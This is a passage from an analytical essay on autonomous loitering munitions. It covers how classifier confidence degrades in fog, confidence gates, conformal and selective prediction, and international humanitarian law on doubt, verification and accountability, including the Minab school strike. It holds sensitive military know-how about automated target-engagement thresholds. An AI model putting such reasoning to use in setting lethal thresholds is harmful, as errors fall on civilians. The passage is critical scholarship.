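Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested that assumption with 16 kinds of image distortion at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew, with every method they tested. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose significantly under larger distortions. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, were the most robust, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

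Confidence scores can also be unreliable on degraded overhead images, which are closer to what a drone sees. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial photographs with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Under cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34 at the third of five levels and 0.15 at the heaviest. Confidence did not fall nearly as far, so almost every network became more overconfident. At the heaviest level, calibration error ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Motion blur had a much smaller effect.

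Lehmann and colleagues ranked the networks by calibration on clean images and again at the third level of cloud, and the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A ministry would therefore learn little from clear-weather trials about which system is best calibrated in cloud. Temperature scaling did not help. For networks trained on satellite and aerial images, the calibration error at the third level of cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. The experiments used simulated image damage and retrained only the last layer of each network, so a fully retrained system might do better.

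Other evidence is more favourable. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer general-purpose image networks tend to be underconfident on familiar images. As distortion increased, accuracy fell towards the level of confidence, and calibration error shrank. A weapon built on such a network would start with confidence below its accuracy, but recalibrating the network on clear images can remove that safety margin. For one of these networks, temperature scaling increased calibration error at the two highest levels of distortion, by 0.034 at the highest. Hekler and colleagues also found that results from ordinary web photographs did not carry over reliably to medical images, so they may not carry over to military ones either.

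*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison, covering 420 models and real changes of conditions, such as a new hospital scanner or a different region. Networks adapted from large pre-trained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and combining networks into ensembles improved calibration further. For single networks, adding a few unrelated images when tuning the confidence scores helped. These gains often came with worse calibration in familiar conditions. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a newer method and reports lower calibration error than most competing methods at every level of distortion in two standard image tests.

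Fog can also remove information that the system needs to identify a target, and better calibration cannot restore it. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes this loss of evidence from a change in how images look. If fog has hidden whether the vehicle has tracks or wheels, an accurate confidence score will be low, and a well-calibrated gate would keep the weapon from firing until the fog cleared.

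### Selective prediction

Three lines of research try to make a gate reliable without perfect scores: selective prediction, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and conformal prediction.

In selective prediction, the gate's threshold sets a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases on which the system acts, and the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower the error rate if wrong predictions tend to score lower than right ones, even when the scores are not true probabilities.

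Engineers can use labelled test images to attach a statistical guarantee to a threshold. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) did this for a classifier that was right on about 93% of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the errors among accepted images in a calibration set and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping that limit below a target. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 5%, the best-performing gate accepted 84.82% of new images, and the classifier was wrong on 2.05% of those.

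The guarantee holds only if the calibration images and later images come from the same population, so a threshold certified on clear-weather images has no guarantee in fog. The guarantee also covers the average error rate, not any individual image. Gogulapati did not test with degraded images.

Recalibration does little to improve selective prediction. Rabanser and Papernot show that methods which rescale all the scores together rarely change their order. If a truck scores higher than a tank before recalibration, it usually still does afterwards, so a gate that admits the same number of vehicles will admit nearly the same ones. A better gate needs scores that rank errors lower, such as those from an ensemble.

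### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A second check could look for objects or conditions that were absent from the software's training data, and stop the weapon whenever it finds one. Some detectors assume that unfamiliar inputs lower the classifier's confidence, so they treat low confidence as a warning. Others assume that the network's internal representation of an unfamiliar image will differ from those of training images, so they measure the distance between them.

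Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that neither assumption is safe. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may confidently label a dog as a truck. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by distance. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the network represented dogs and cats in much the same way. A detector could likewise fail to flag a civilian vehicle that has the same outline as an armoured one.

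Gaus and colleagues withheld some categories of human activity from training. On one set of videos, the software was on average more confident about the unfamiliar activities (0.738) than the familiar ones (0.663). The withheld activities were easier to detect as unfamiliar when they were rare and differed more from the rest. These methods may therefore flag a camel on the road as unfamiliar more readily than a new type of truck.

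Fog is easier to detect than an unfamiliar vehicle, since an instrument can measure visibility without classifying anything. A designer could forbid engagement below a minimum visibility, whatever the confidence score. This rule would protect against foreseen conditions such as fog, but not against a new kind of decoy or vehicle in clear air.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of plausible labels. The method guarantees that the set contains the true label in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. A gate could then let the weapon engage only if "armoured vehicle" is the sole label in the set.

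To build the sets, engineers take calibration images with known labels and record, for each one, 1 minus the probability the software assigned to the true label. With 99 images and a 90% target, they sort these numbers and take the 90th smallest. If that number is 0.70, the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. If the software assigns a vehicle 0.60 for "armoured vehicle" and 0.35 for "truck", the set includes both labels and the weapon does not fire. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, the set includes only "armoured vehicle".

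The guarantee holds for any kind of network, even if its scores are uncalibrated, as long as the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that they could have arrived in any order without changing the statistics. Foggy images do not meet this condition if all the calibration images show clear air. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines the effect of changed conditions in data from the COVID-19 pandemic. The sets contained the true answer between 83.6% and 99.9% of the time in validation, against a target of 90%, and between 12% and 100% of the time after conditions changed.

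Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a system can reach 90% by succeeding on familiar kinds of case while failing systematically on others. If one vehicle in 20 is an unusual food truck, the system could get every one of them wrong and still meet the target. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, observed this pattern when they calibrated on photographs and tested on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. Average coverage was about 86%, close to the 90% target, but coverage for the worst categories was zero. Nothing they measured on the photographs predicted which categories would fail.

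The average also includes vehicles that the weapon would never attack. On the invented road in fog, the system labels 93% of vehicles correctly. Even if the calibration images came from the same road in the same fog, sets with one label each would satisfy a 90% guarantee. But the weapon acts only on the sets labelled "armoured vehicle", and 61% of those would be wrong. Engineers can calibrate each category separately if they have enough labelled images of every category. Sharma and Dutta found that separate calibration on photographs did not carry over to sketches, and that only labelled sketches substantially improved results for the worst categories.

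One proposed repair gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies such weights after an alarm signals a change. The weights restore the guarantee only if they accurately reflect how much more common each kind of input has become. Reweighting cannot correct for fog if the calibration set contains no foggy images.

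*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a method can offer a guarantee under arbitrary changes in conditions only if it makes assumptions about those changes or declines to act in some cases. Some of the methods it describes reject a whole set of inputs instead of judging each one. For a weapon, this would mean calling off the mission when fog comes in.

### Why confident errors pass the gate

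A confidence gate uses only the score. If a truck scores 0.99 as an armoured vehicle, it passes a threshold of 0.95, just as a tank with the same score would. Raising the threshold to 0.995 would block this truck, but it would also block every tank that scores less and still let through a truck that scores 0.999. Only a threshold that no object can reach would prevent all such errors, and it would also prevent the weapon from ever firing.

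Lehmann and colleagues measured how much this limits a gate in practice. Averaged over the kinds of damage they simulated, about 10% of test images were both misclassified with confidence above 0.9 and unusually far from their clean versions in the network's internal representation. They then let each network abstain on the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. This raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to nothing as the damage increased. Abstaining slightly lowered accuracy for a few of the most overconfident networks.

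One suggestion is to base abstention on the network's internal description of the image, which does reflect the damage, but it is unclear whether this would work. Another sensor could help if it fails for different reasons than the first, as with the radar and camera combinations described earlier.

Decoys can also score high, and better decoys pass the gate more easily. Even a correct score can lead to an unlawful strike. For example, an armoured ambulance may well score high as an armoured vehicle, but the law protects it.

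### What a gate achieves with rough scores

A confidence gate can work even when its scores are imperfect. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that Chow's rule depends only on whether a probability is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If a weapon's threshold is 0.95, a score of 0.97 is harmless when the true probability is 0.99, but dangerous when it is 0.60 because the gate allows a shot it should block.

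According to findings cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are badly wrong, and separate thresholds for different categories can help. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that the rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice.

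Gaus and colleagues found that a confidence gate can reduce errors even when its uncertainty scores are only weakly correlated with error. Their software recognised human activities in video and was wrong 36.5% of the time on one dataset. The correlation between uncertainty and error was about 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. When the system acted only on the most confident tenth of its predictions, the error rate fell to 19.9%. Changing the threshold had a much larger effect than changing the scoring method, which altered accuracy by less than half a percentage point in one comparison.

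The gate's benefit depended on how accurate the software already was. On a dataset where the software was right only 46% of the time, the gate did not reduce errors after the researchers removed half of the video frames. A gate may also fail to reduce errors in fog, which can turn a competent recogniser into a poor one during a single flight.

Suppose that on the invented road, a stricter threshold in fog cuts the number of flagged military vehicles from 30 to 15 and flagged civilian vehicles from 47.5 to 5. The gate would prevent almost nine-tenths of the wrongful strikes, but it would also prevent half the strikes on real targets. One in four of the remaining strikes would still hit a civilian vehicle.

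## How certain does the law require an attacker to be?

Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, do everything feasible to verify a target, and call off an attack once a mistake becomes apparent, but the Protocol sets no numerical level of certainty. States and scholars disagree about how much doubt rules out an attack, though most say it depends on the circumstances. A threshold fixed before launch can account for only some of those circumstances.

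### The rules in the treaty

Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must consider that person to be one. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The negotiating states adopted Article 52(3) by 64 votes to none, with six abstentions, according to Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*.

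The presumption in Article 52(3) may not cover a truck. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that it does not cover means of transport, because they are not ordinarily devoted to civilian purposes alone. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on objects outside the presumption, especially those that would be lawful targets only because of their use. Even if Nasu and Watts are right, Article 50(1) protects the truck's driver.

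Article 52(3) also deals with doubt about how an object is being used, whereas on the foggy road the doubt is about what the object is. The duty to verify in Article 57(2)(a)(i) covers both kinds of doubt. Under it, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to confirm that the target, whether a truck or a school, is a military objective and is neither civilian nor specially protected.

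Article 57(2)(b) applies once an attack is under way or about to begin. Attackers must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

### How much doubt is too much?

The drafters left "doubt" undefined. Schmitt and Schauss recount that the negotiating conference rejected two proposals for when the presumption would end. Australia proposed keeping it until someone established the person's status. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed keeping it until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

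States have since adopted different standards. Law professor Adil Haque compares them in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*. The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of the doubt if there is any uncertainty, and Spain has a similar standard. The United Kingdom and France apply the rule only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information. They add that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation.

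This qualification matters less for a weapon with nobody on board. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to be sure may be killed while waiting, but if the loitering munition holds fire, troops are in danger only when the vehicle below is about to attack someone.

Expert groups have mostly settled on a standard of reasonableness. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, forbids an attack if there is enough doubt that a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances would hold back. The Tallinn Manual on cyber operations reports that its experts agreed that "some doubt" does not by itself make an attack unlawful, but could not agree on how much doubt would.

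The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also used a reasonableness test in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. Michael Schmitt quotes the passage in the same Articles of War series. Under this test, an attacker may not target a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. An honest belief is not enough if it is unreasonable, but a reasonable belief can meet the test even if later facts prove it wrong.

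### What is feasible?

A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Haque applies this standard in Just Security to coalition airstrikes that destroyed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul in September 2015 and killed four people. Drones had filmed the homes for a total of 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, which the coalition interpreted as access control at an Islamic State site. Haque objects that men open gates at family homes too. To verify a target, an attacker needs evidence inconsistent with civilian status.

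If trucks and armoured vehicles both appear in fog as large, warm shapes, seeing such a shape does not make either one more likely, and neither do ten more frames of the same image. A closer pass that could show tracks or wheels would provide better evidence, as would a second sensor that fog does not affect. Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon and tactics, so feasible precautions include choices made before launch. A commander who expects fog may have to send a munition with radar, if one is available, or wait for clearer weather.

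Verification can also fail when the sensors work. On 28 February 2026, a US Tomahawk missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, according to a preliminary US inquiry described in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026). At least 165 people died. The Defense Intelligence Agency still classified the building as part of a naval base, although a fence had separated it from the base about a decade earlier. Officers reportedly produced the target coordinates without checking this classification against current imagery. The article says this is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. The data on this fixed building had years to go out of date, but reports of vehicles on a road can become useless within hours.

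### The 2023 change to the US manual

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so its military relies on its own reading of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. When the Department of Defense first published its *Law of War Manual* in 2015, it denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It reversed this position in July 2023. Under the new text, set out in the law journal note *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

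The revised manual still allows commanders to attack "even if they have some doubt". They must decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and comply with their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. Good faith means an honest and genuine belief, and there is no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. Speculation is not enough, so a commander may not, for example, attack a man merely because he is of military age.

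Schmitt welcomed the change as consistent with customary law. Nasu and Watts objected that the new presumption is broader than the treaty's because it applies from the start, not only in cases of doubt. They also feared that it would make soldiers hesitate. Its practical effect is hard to judge from outside. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the department's center for protecting civilians had cut most of its staff.

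A confidence gate resembles the revised presumption in that it holds fire unless the evidence that an object is a target is strong enough. But that evidence is usually limited to the object's appearance, whereas the manual also lists enemy tactics, intelligence estimates and signs of civilian presence as relevant.

### Does the required certainty vary?

Schmitt and Schauss argue that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They borrow this reasoning from the rule of proportionality, under which a large military advantage can justify more harm to civilians. Armed forces use phrases that sound like fixed thresholds, such as "positive identification" in US rules for Iraq and Afghanistan and "near certainty" in a 2013 US policy on counterterrorism strikes. Schmitt and Schauss regard these as operational rules or policy choices that can be stricter than the law.

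Haque mainly objects that balancing can permit attacks on people who are probably civilians. *Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque 2012) proposes instead that soldiers must at least reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. Haque's later work, as Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, adds two conditions for such a belief. The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence to the contrary, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all.

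Above this minimum, Haque also lets the required certainty vary, but weights it against attacking because he considers killing an innocent person worse than failing to stop a killing. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they seem about to attack a much larger group, a reasonable belief that they are combatants is enough. If they threaten about three people, the soldier must be more confident. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be fully convinced.

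Geoffrey Corn, whose work Schmitt and Schauss also describe, adapts the standards US courts apply to police searches. He would accept reasonable suspicion for military equipment and personnel, but require probable cause for normally civilian objects and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who may be taking part in the fighting. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) would replace Haque's minimum with a preponderance of the evidence, partly because relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. The paper gives little or no weight to the difference between killing and letting die.

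### Turning the theories into a threshold

Schmitt and Schauss express their view as a formula. Let p be the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, V the value of the desired military effect, and H the weight of the harm if the target is civilian. Let k be the chance that the strike destroys whatever it hits, and n the degree to which destroying the target produces the desired effect. The formula permits an attack when

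V · p · k · n > H · (1 − p) · k

If n is 1, this rearranges to p > H / (H + V), which has the same form as the threshold derived earlier from the consequences of error. If H and V are equal, p must exceed 0.5.

The chance of destruction may depend on what is hit. For example, a small munition might destroy every truck it hits but only half the tanks. If H and V are equal, the threshold would then rise from one-half to two-thirds.

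Haque objects that the formula can permit a strike on an object that is probably civilian. By the same algebra, the threshold falls to 0.2 if the effect is worth four times the harm. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically and say that nobody can calculate the value of an attack precisely. But they accept that a valuable enough target may justify an attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification.

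The hypothetical road from the discussion of confidence gates illustrates what each view would require. The table assumes the commander knows only that a vehicle was flagged, so the probability that it is military equals the share of flagged vehicles that are military.

| Conditions | Share of flagged vehicles that are military | Target value needed under the balancing formula, as a multiple of the harm from a mistaken strike | More likely military than not? |
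|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 83% | 0.2 | Yes |
| Fog | 39% | 1.6 | No |
| Fog, with a stricter threshold | 75% | 0.33 | Yes |

A preponderance standard is the easiest to program. In fog, it would forbid firing at the original threshold but permit it at the stricter one. Haque gives no percentages, but hardly anyone would be fully convinced at 75%, and a vehicle driving slowly along a road does not pose an obvious immediate threat.

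Haque's requirement of reliable evidence is harder to program, because a score of 0.9 may come from a sharp image or from a few grey pixels, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. A rule that forbids firing below a minimum visibility would meet part of this requirement. Corn's categories cause a different problem, because the software would need to know whether the object is military equipment before it could choose the standard for deciding that.

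The balancing view is easy to write as a formula, but applying it requires values for V and H at the moment of the strike. A commander could set these values for each mission, but the threshold would be out of date if the enemy began to retreat or refugees reached the road after launch. A designer could satisfy either theory more safely by setting the threshold for the least favourable circumstances the weapon might encounter, though the weapon would then miss more targets.

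### Why a label does not settle legal status

A correct label can still lead to an unlawful strike. The label "truck" does not show what the truck is carrying, and even a tank is a lawful target only if destroying it offers a military advantage at the time. A burnt-out tank may still match a target profile, but striking it again would probably achieve nothing.

Surrender changes people's legal status without changing how they or their vehicle look to a classifier. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The protection applies whether the attacker recognises their status or merely should recognise it in the circumstances. If a tank's crew climb out with their hands raised, the software may still classify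 the target as "armoured vehicle", and fog may hide the crew altogether. If surrender was foreseeable, a commander cannot easily rely on the weapon's inability to detect it.

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they participate directly in hostilities, which depends on their conduct and its context. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a person digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. Software could correctly report "person with shovel" without establishing whether that person is participating directly in hostilities. The Reiss Center on Law and Security points out that members of armed groups often live among civilians and may not wear uniforms.

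Lawyers also disagree about which members of an armed group are targetable as such. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the US approach with that of the ICRC, under which a member becomes targetable by taking on a continuous combat function. Schmitt and Schauss hold that any member is targetable, apart from medical and religious personnel. Two armies could therefore agree on every fact about a group's cook and still classify the cook differently, a disagreement that engineers cannot resolve with more training data.

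### Whose belief counts?

The duty to verify applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack, and the *Galić* test depends on what the person contemplating an attack could reasonably believe. Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, argues in Articles of War's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025) that these duties apply to humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. On an opposing reading, Article 57 requires an analysis, which a person or a machine may perform as long as the result is good enough. Even under that reading, a state would need a human to decide that the machine's analysis was good enough for the conditions.

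When the radio link to the munition fails, nobody sees the score it assigns to the vehicle in the fog, so the relevant belief is the commander's at launch. The commander has never seen this vehicle, and so has to believe that whatever passes the confidence gate on this road during the next hour will be a military objective. To believe that reasonably, the commander needs to know how the weapon performs in the expected weather and traffic.

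Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) similarly argues that when armed forces use software to help analysts find targets, their duty to verify must include checking the software's accuracy and reliability. The argument is stronger for a weapon that fires without an analyst, since nobody will review its output before the strike.

A commander can also gain certainty by limiting when and where the weapon is used. Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one in ten school buses for them. Launching it at night, when buses are usually empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools would greatly reduce the danger. Trumbull argues that such limits can make its use lawful without better software. But if engineers measured the error rate for buses by day, the drone may mistake a larger share of them at night.

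### Cancelling an attack after the link is lost

Article 57(2)(b) does not specify to whom a mistake must become apparent. While the communications link works, this includes the operator, who can cancel the strike. If the link is lost, no person learns of the mistake, so on a literal reading the duty to cancel the strike never arises.

Older weapons support the literal reading. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and Trumbull notes that circumstances can change while any long-range weapon is in flight. But a shell lands within minutes, whereas the munition searches for an hour, and the commander chose that duration. According to Just Security, the duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies throughout planning and execution. A commander who expects jamming could meet this duty by shortening the search or by setting the weapon to abort when contact is lost. A setting that lets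 the weapon continue searching for an hour over a road that civilians use would be harder to justify.

The three missiles that struck the compound in Minab raise the same issue. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second missile hit. Nobody has publicly established whether officers knew the result of the first strike before releasing the others. According to the same article, programming later strikes in advance, with no human reassessment, would raise a separate serious concern.

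Software can take over part of the duty, for instance by breaking off the attack when a bus enters the blast area. But if the classifier has confidently mistaken a truck for an armoured vehicle, that same classifier will not detect the error.

Fog alone does not trigger Article 57(2)(b), because it makes a target's status uncertain without showing that the target is civilian. But an operator who sees both images turn grey in fog while the link still works can no longer use them to verify the next target, and should suspend the attack unless another source is available.

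### When the attacker is wrong

Lawyers disagree about whether a commander breaks IHL if the munition destroys a food truck when the commander honestly and reasonably believed it would strike only armour. Trumbull holds that the law does not impose strict liability for harm to civilians, so a reasonable, good-faith assessment is enough. Just Security describes distinction as an objective duty, under which the target must actually be a military objective, but notes that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief.

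An unreasonable mistake is a violation on either view. Failing to take feasible steps to verify the target is a separate violation. *Mistakes in War* (2024) examines how the law treats such cases, including a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians and that the Pentagon later called a "tragic mistake".

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Few authorities accept mistake of fact as an excuse for a state, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*. But if the rule on distinction forbids only unreasonable attacks, a state that makes a reasonable mistake has broken no rule and needs no excuse. Whether the truck driver's family is owed reparation therefore also depends on how the disagreement about distinction is resolved.

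A weapon's autonomy changes little here, since a state's forces chose to launch it. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) proposes treating a weapon as an agent of the state if it can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework. A munition with a fixed confidence gate does not meet that condition.

War crimes require a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Just Security concludes that mistakenly attacking a school because of old data falls well short of that standard if nobody involved knew the building was a school.

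The Yugoslav tribunal applied a broader standard. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites its finding in *Galić* that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. As an example of recklessness, the jurist Antonio Cassese described someone who shells a town despite a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians. Kumar adds that not all scholars accept recklessness as sufficient, and that the US military generally reads "willfully" as requiring a deliberate act. After its 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, the military acknowledged violations by some personnel but said these were not war crimes because the term was typically reserved for intentional acts.

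### Who answers for the threshold?

Whoever sets a confidence threshold accepts some rate of error in advance. If each strike has a 5% chance of hitting a civilian object, the chance of at least one such hit over 20 independent strikes is about 64%. At 25% per strike, as on the foggy road with the stricter gate, it is more than 99%. The person who chose the threshold may therefore know that mistaken strikes will almost certainly occur, without knowing where they will occur or whom they will hit.

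It is unsettled whether this kind of knowledge could support a war crimes charge. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor could argue that a predictable share of mistaken strikes meets the second test. The defence would reply that the weapon was aimed only at military objectives and that the threshold was meant to prevent mistakes. A recklessness standard fits the facts better, because it depends on whether the risk was high and unjustifiable. An officer who lowered the threshold in fog after seeing the test results would have a much weaker defence than one who followed an approved setting in approved conditions.

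Responsibility may also be divided so that no single person meets the mental element. An engineer may choose a setting of 0.95 from clear-air tests without knowing where the weapon will fly, and a commander may then trust it without knowing how the engineer chose it. The engineer may not be one of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But a commander who knows that conditions differ from those tested cannot reasonably rely on the setting.

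Dereliction of duty, a lesser offence under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, requires no intent to strike civilians. Service members commit it if they negligently fail to perform a duty that they knew of or should have known of. According to Just Security, this is a more realistic basis for prosecuting individuals over Minab than a war crimes charge. The offence could also apply to an officer who approved a threshold without checking what conditions the tests had covered. It applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian engineer who chose the same threshold at a manufacturer.

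## What does meaningful human control require when the machine is unsure?

Most accounts of meaningful human control require people to know enough about a weapon and its surroundings to foresee what it may strike. They differ over whether someone must also judge each strike as it happens. This disagreement matters most when the software's identification of a target is uncertain and the weapon has lost contact with its operator, as on the foggy road.

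### The origin of the phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews. The British government had promised to keep weapons under human control. But in a 2011 note, its defence ministry called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry considered this legal if the system assessed the principles of IHL appropriately. Article 36 objected that a promise of "human control" alone excludes very little, because a person sets some mission parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon.

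Article 36 set out requirements for meaningful human control. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why each object has been proposed as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. This control must apply to each attack, although one attack may include several target objects.

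Others soon dropped the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward* warns that the shorter phrase could mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. In the road example, whether there was meaningful control depends on which of these someone means. The commander controlled the munition in the sense of choosing its search area and flight time. But after the link dropped, nobody knew which vehicle the software had matched or why, so nobody had the information about the strike that Article 36 requires.

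### Informed decisions and tested weapons

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts instead from how armed forces already use weapons. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. They still count this as meaningful control because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge to judge whether the shot is lawful. They contrast the pilot with a person in a room who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on, without making any real decision.

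Horowitz and Scharre conclude that operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained, so that they can control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics and campaigners. That standard would require "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. The comparison is weaker for a weapon that selects its own target, because a catapult crew chooses where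 to aim even though it may not know who is behind the wall.

Under Horowitz and Scharre's test, a commander can still have control over the munition after the radio link is lost, because the commander's knowledge at launch matters more. A commander who had seen a forecast of fog, and test results showing how often the munition mistakes trucks for armour in fog, could make an informed decision, which might well be not to launch. Clear-air results alone would not be enough. If nobody had tested the munition in fog, it would also fail the requirement for adequate testing.

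The light-bulb example also applies to confidence gates. Suppose the link works and an operator, who can see only a grey image, approves every vehicle that scores above 0.95. The operator is then responding to the score in much the same way as the person in the room responds to the light. Article 36 (2015) likewise says that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

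### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory of moral responsibility into a definition that engineers could use as a design requirement. Under that theory, people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions from this, which they call tracking and tracing.

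Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The commander has reasons to destroy enemy armour and to spare food trucks. The munition tracks these reasons if it would strike an armoured vehicle but hold fire if the same warm shape were a truck. It must do so across a wide range of circumstances, though not perfectly, and somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough.

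A correct strike does not show that a weapon was tracking. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, rain has stopped play at Wimbledon and the BBC is showing last year's final. A viewer who thinks the broadcast is live sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal and concludes that he has won this year's title. Federer does go on to win, so the viewer is right, but the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Similarly, in fog the munition could hit a tank even though it would have given a truck the same score. To check for tracking, testers therefore have to show the software both trucks and tanks in fog.

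A confidence gate supports tracking only if confidence scores fall as images get worse. In the experiments by Lehmann and colleagues described earlier, simulated cloud reduced accuracy much more than confidence. A gate using such scores would keep permitting strikes after the software had largely stopped responding to what was on the road.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the weapon understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know that the software performs badly in fog but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software. Neither has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even if nobody intended to misuse it.

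Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for deciding to drink. A commander who launches into forecast fog without asking how the munition performs in it is in a similar position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make it unduly difficult for users to find out.

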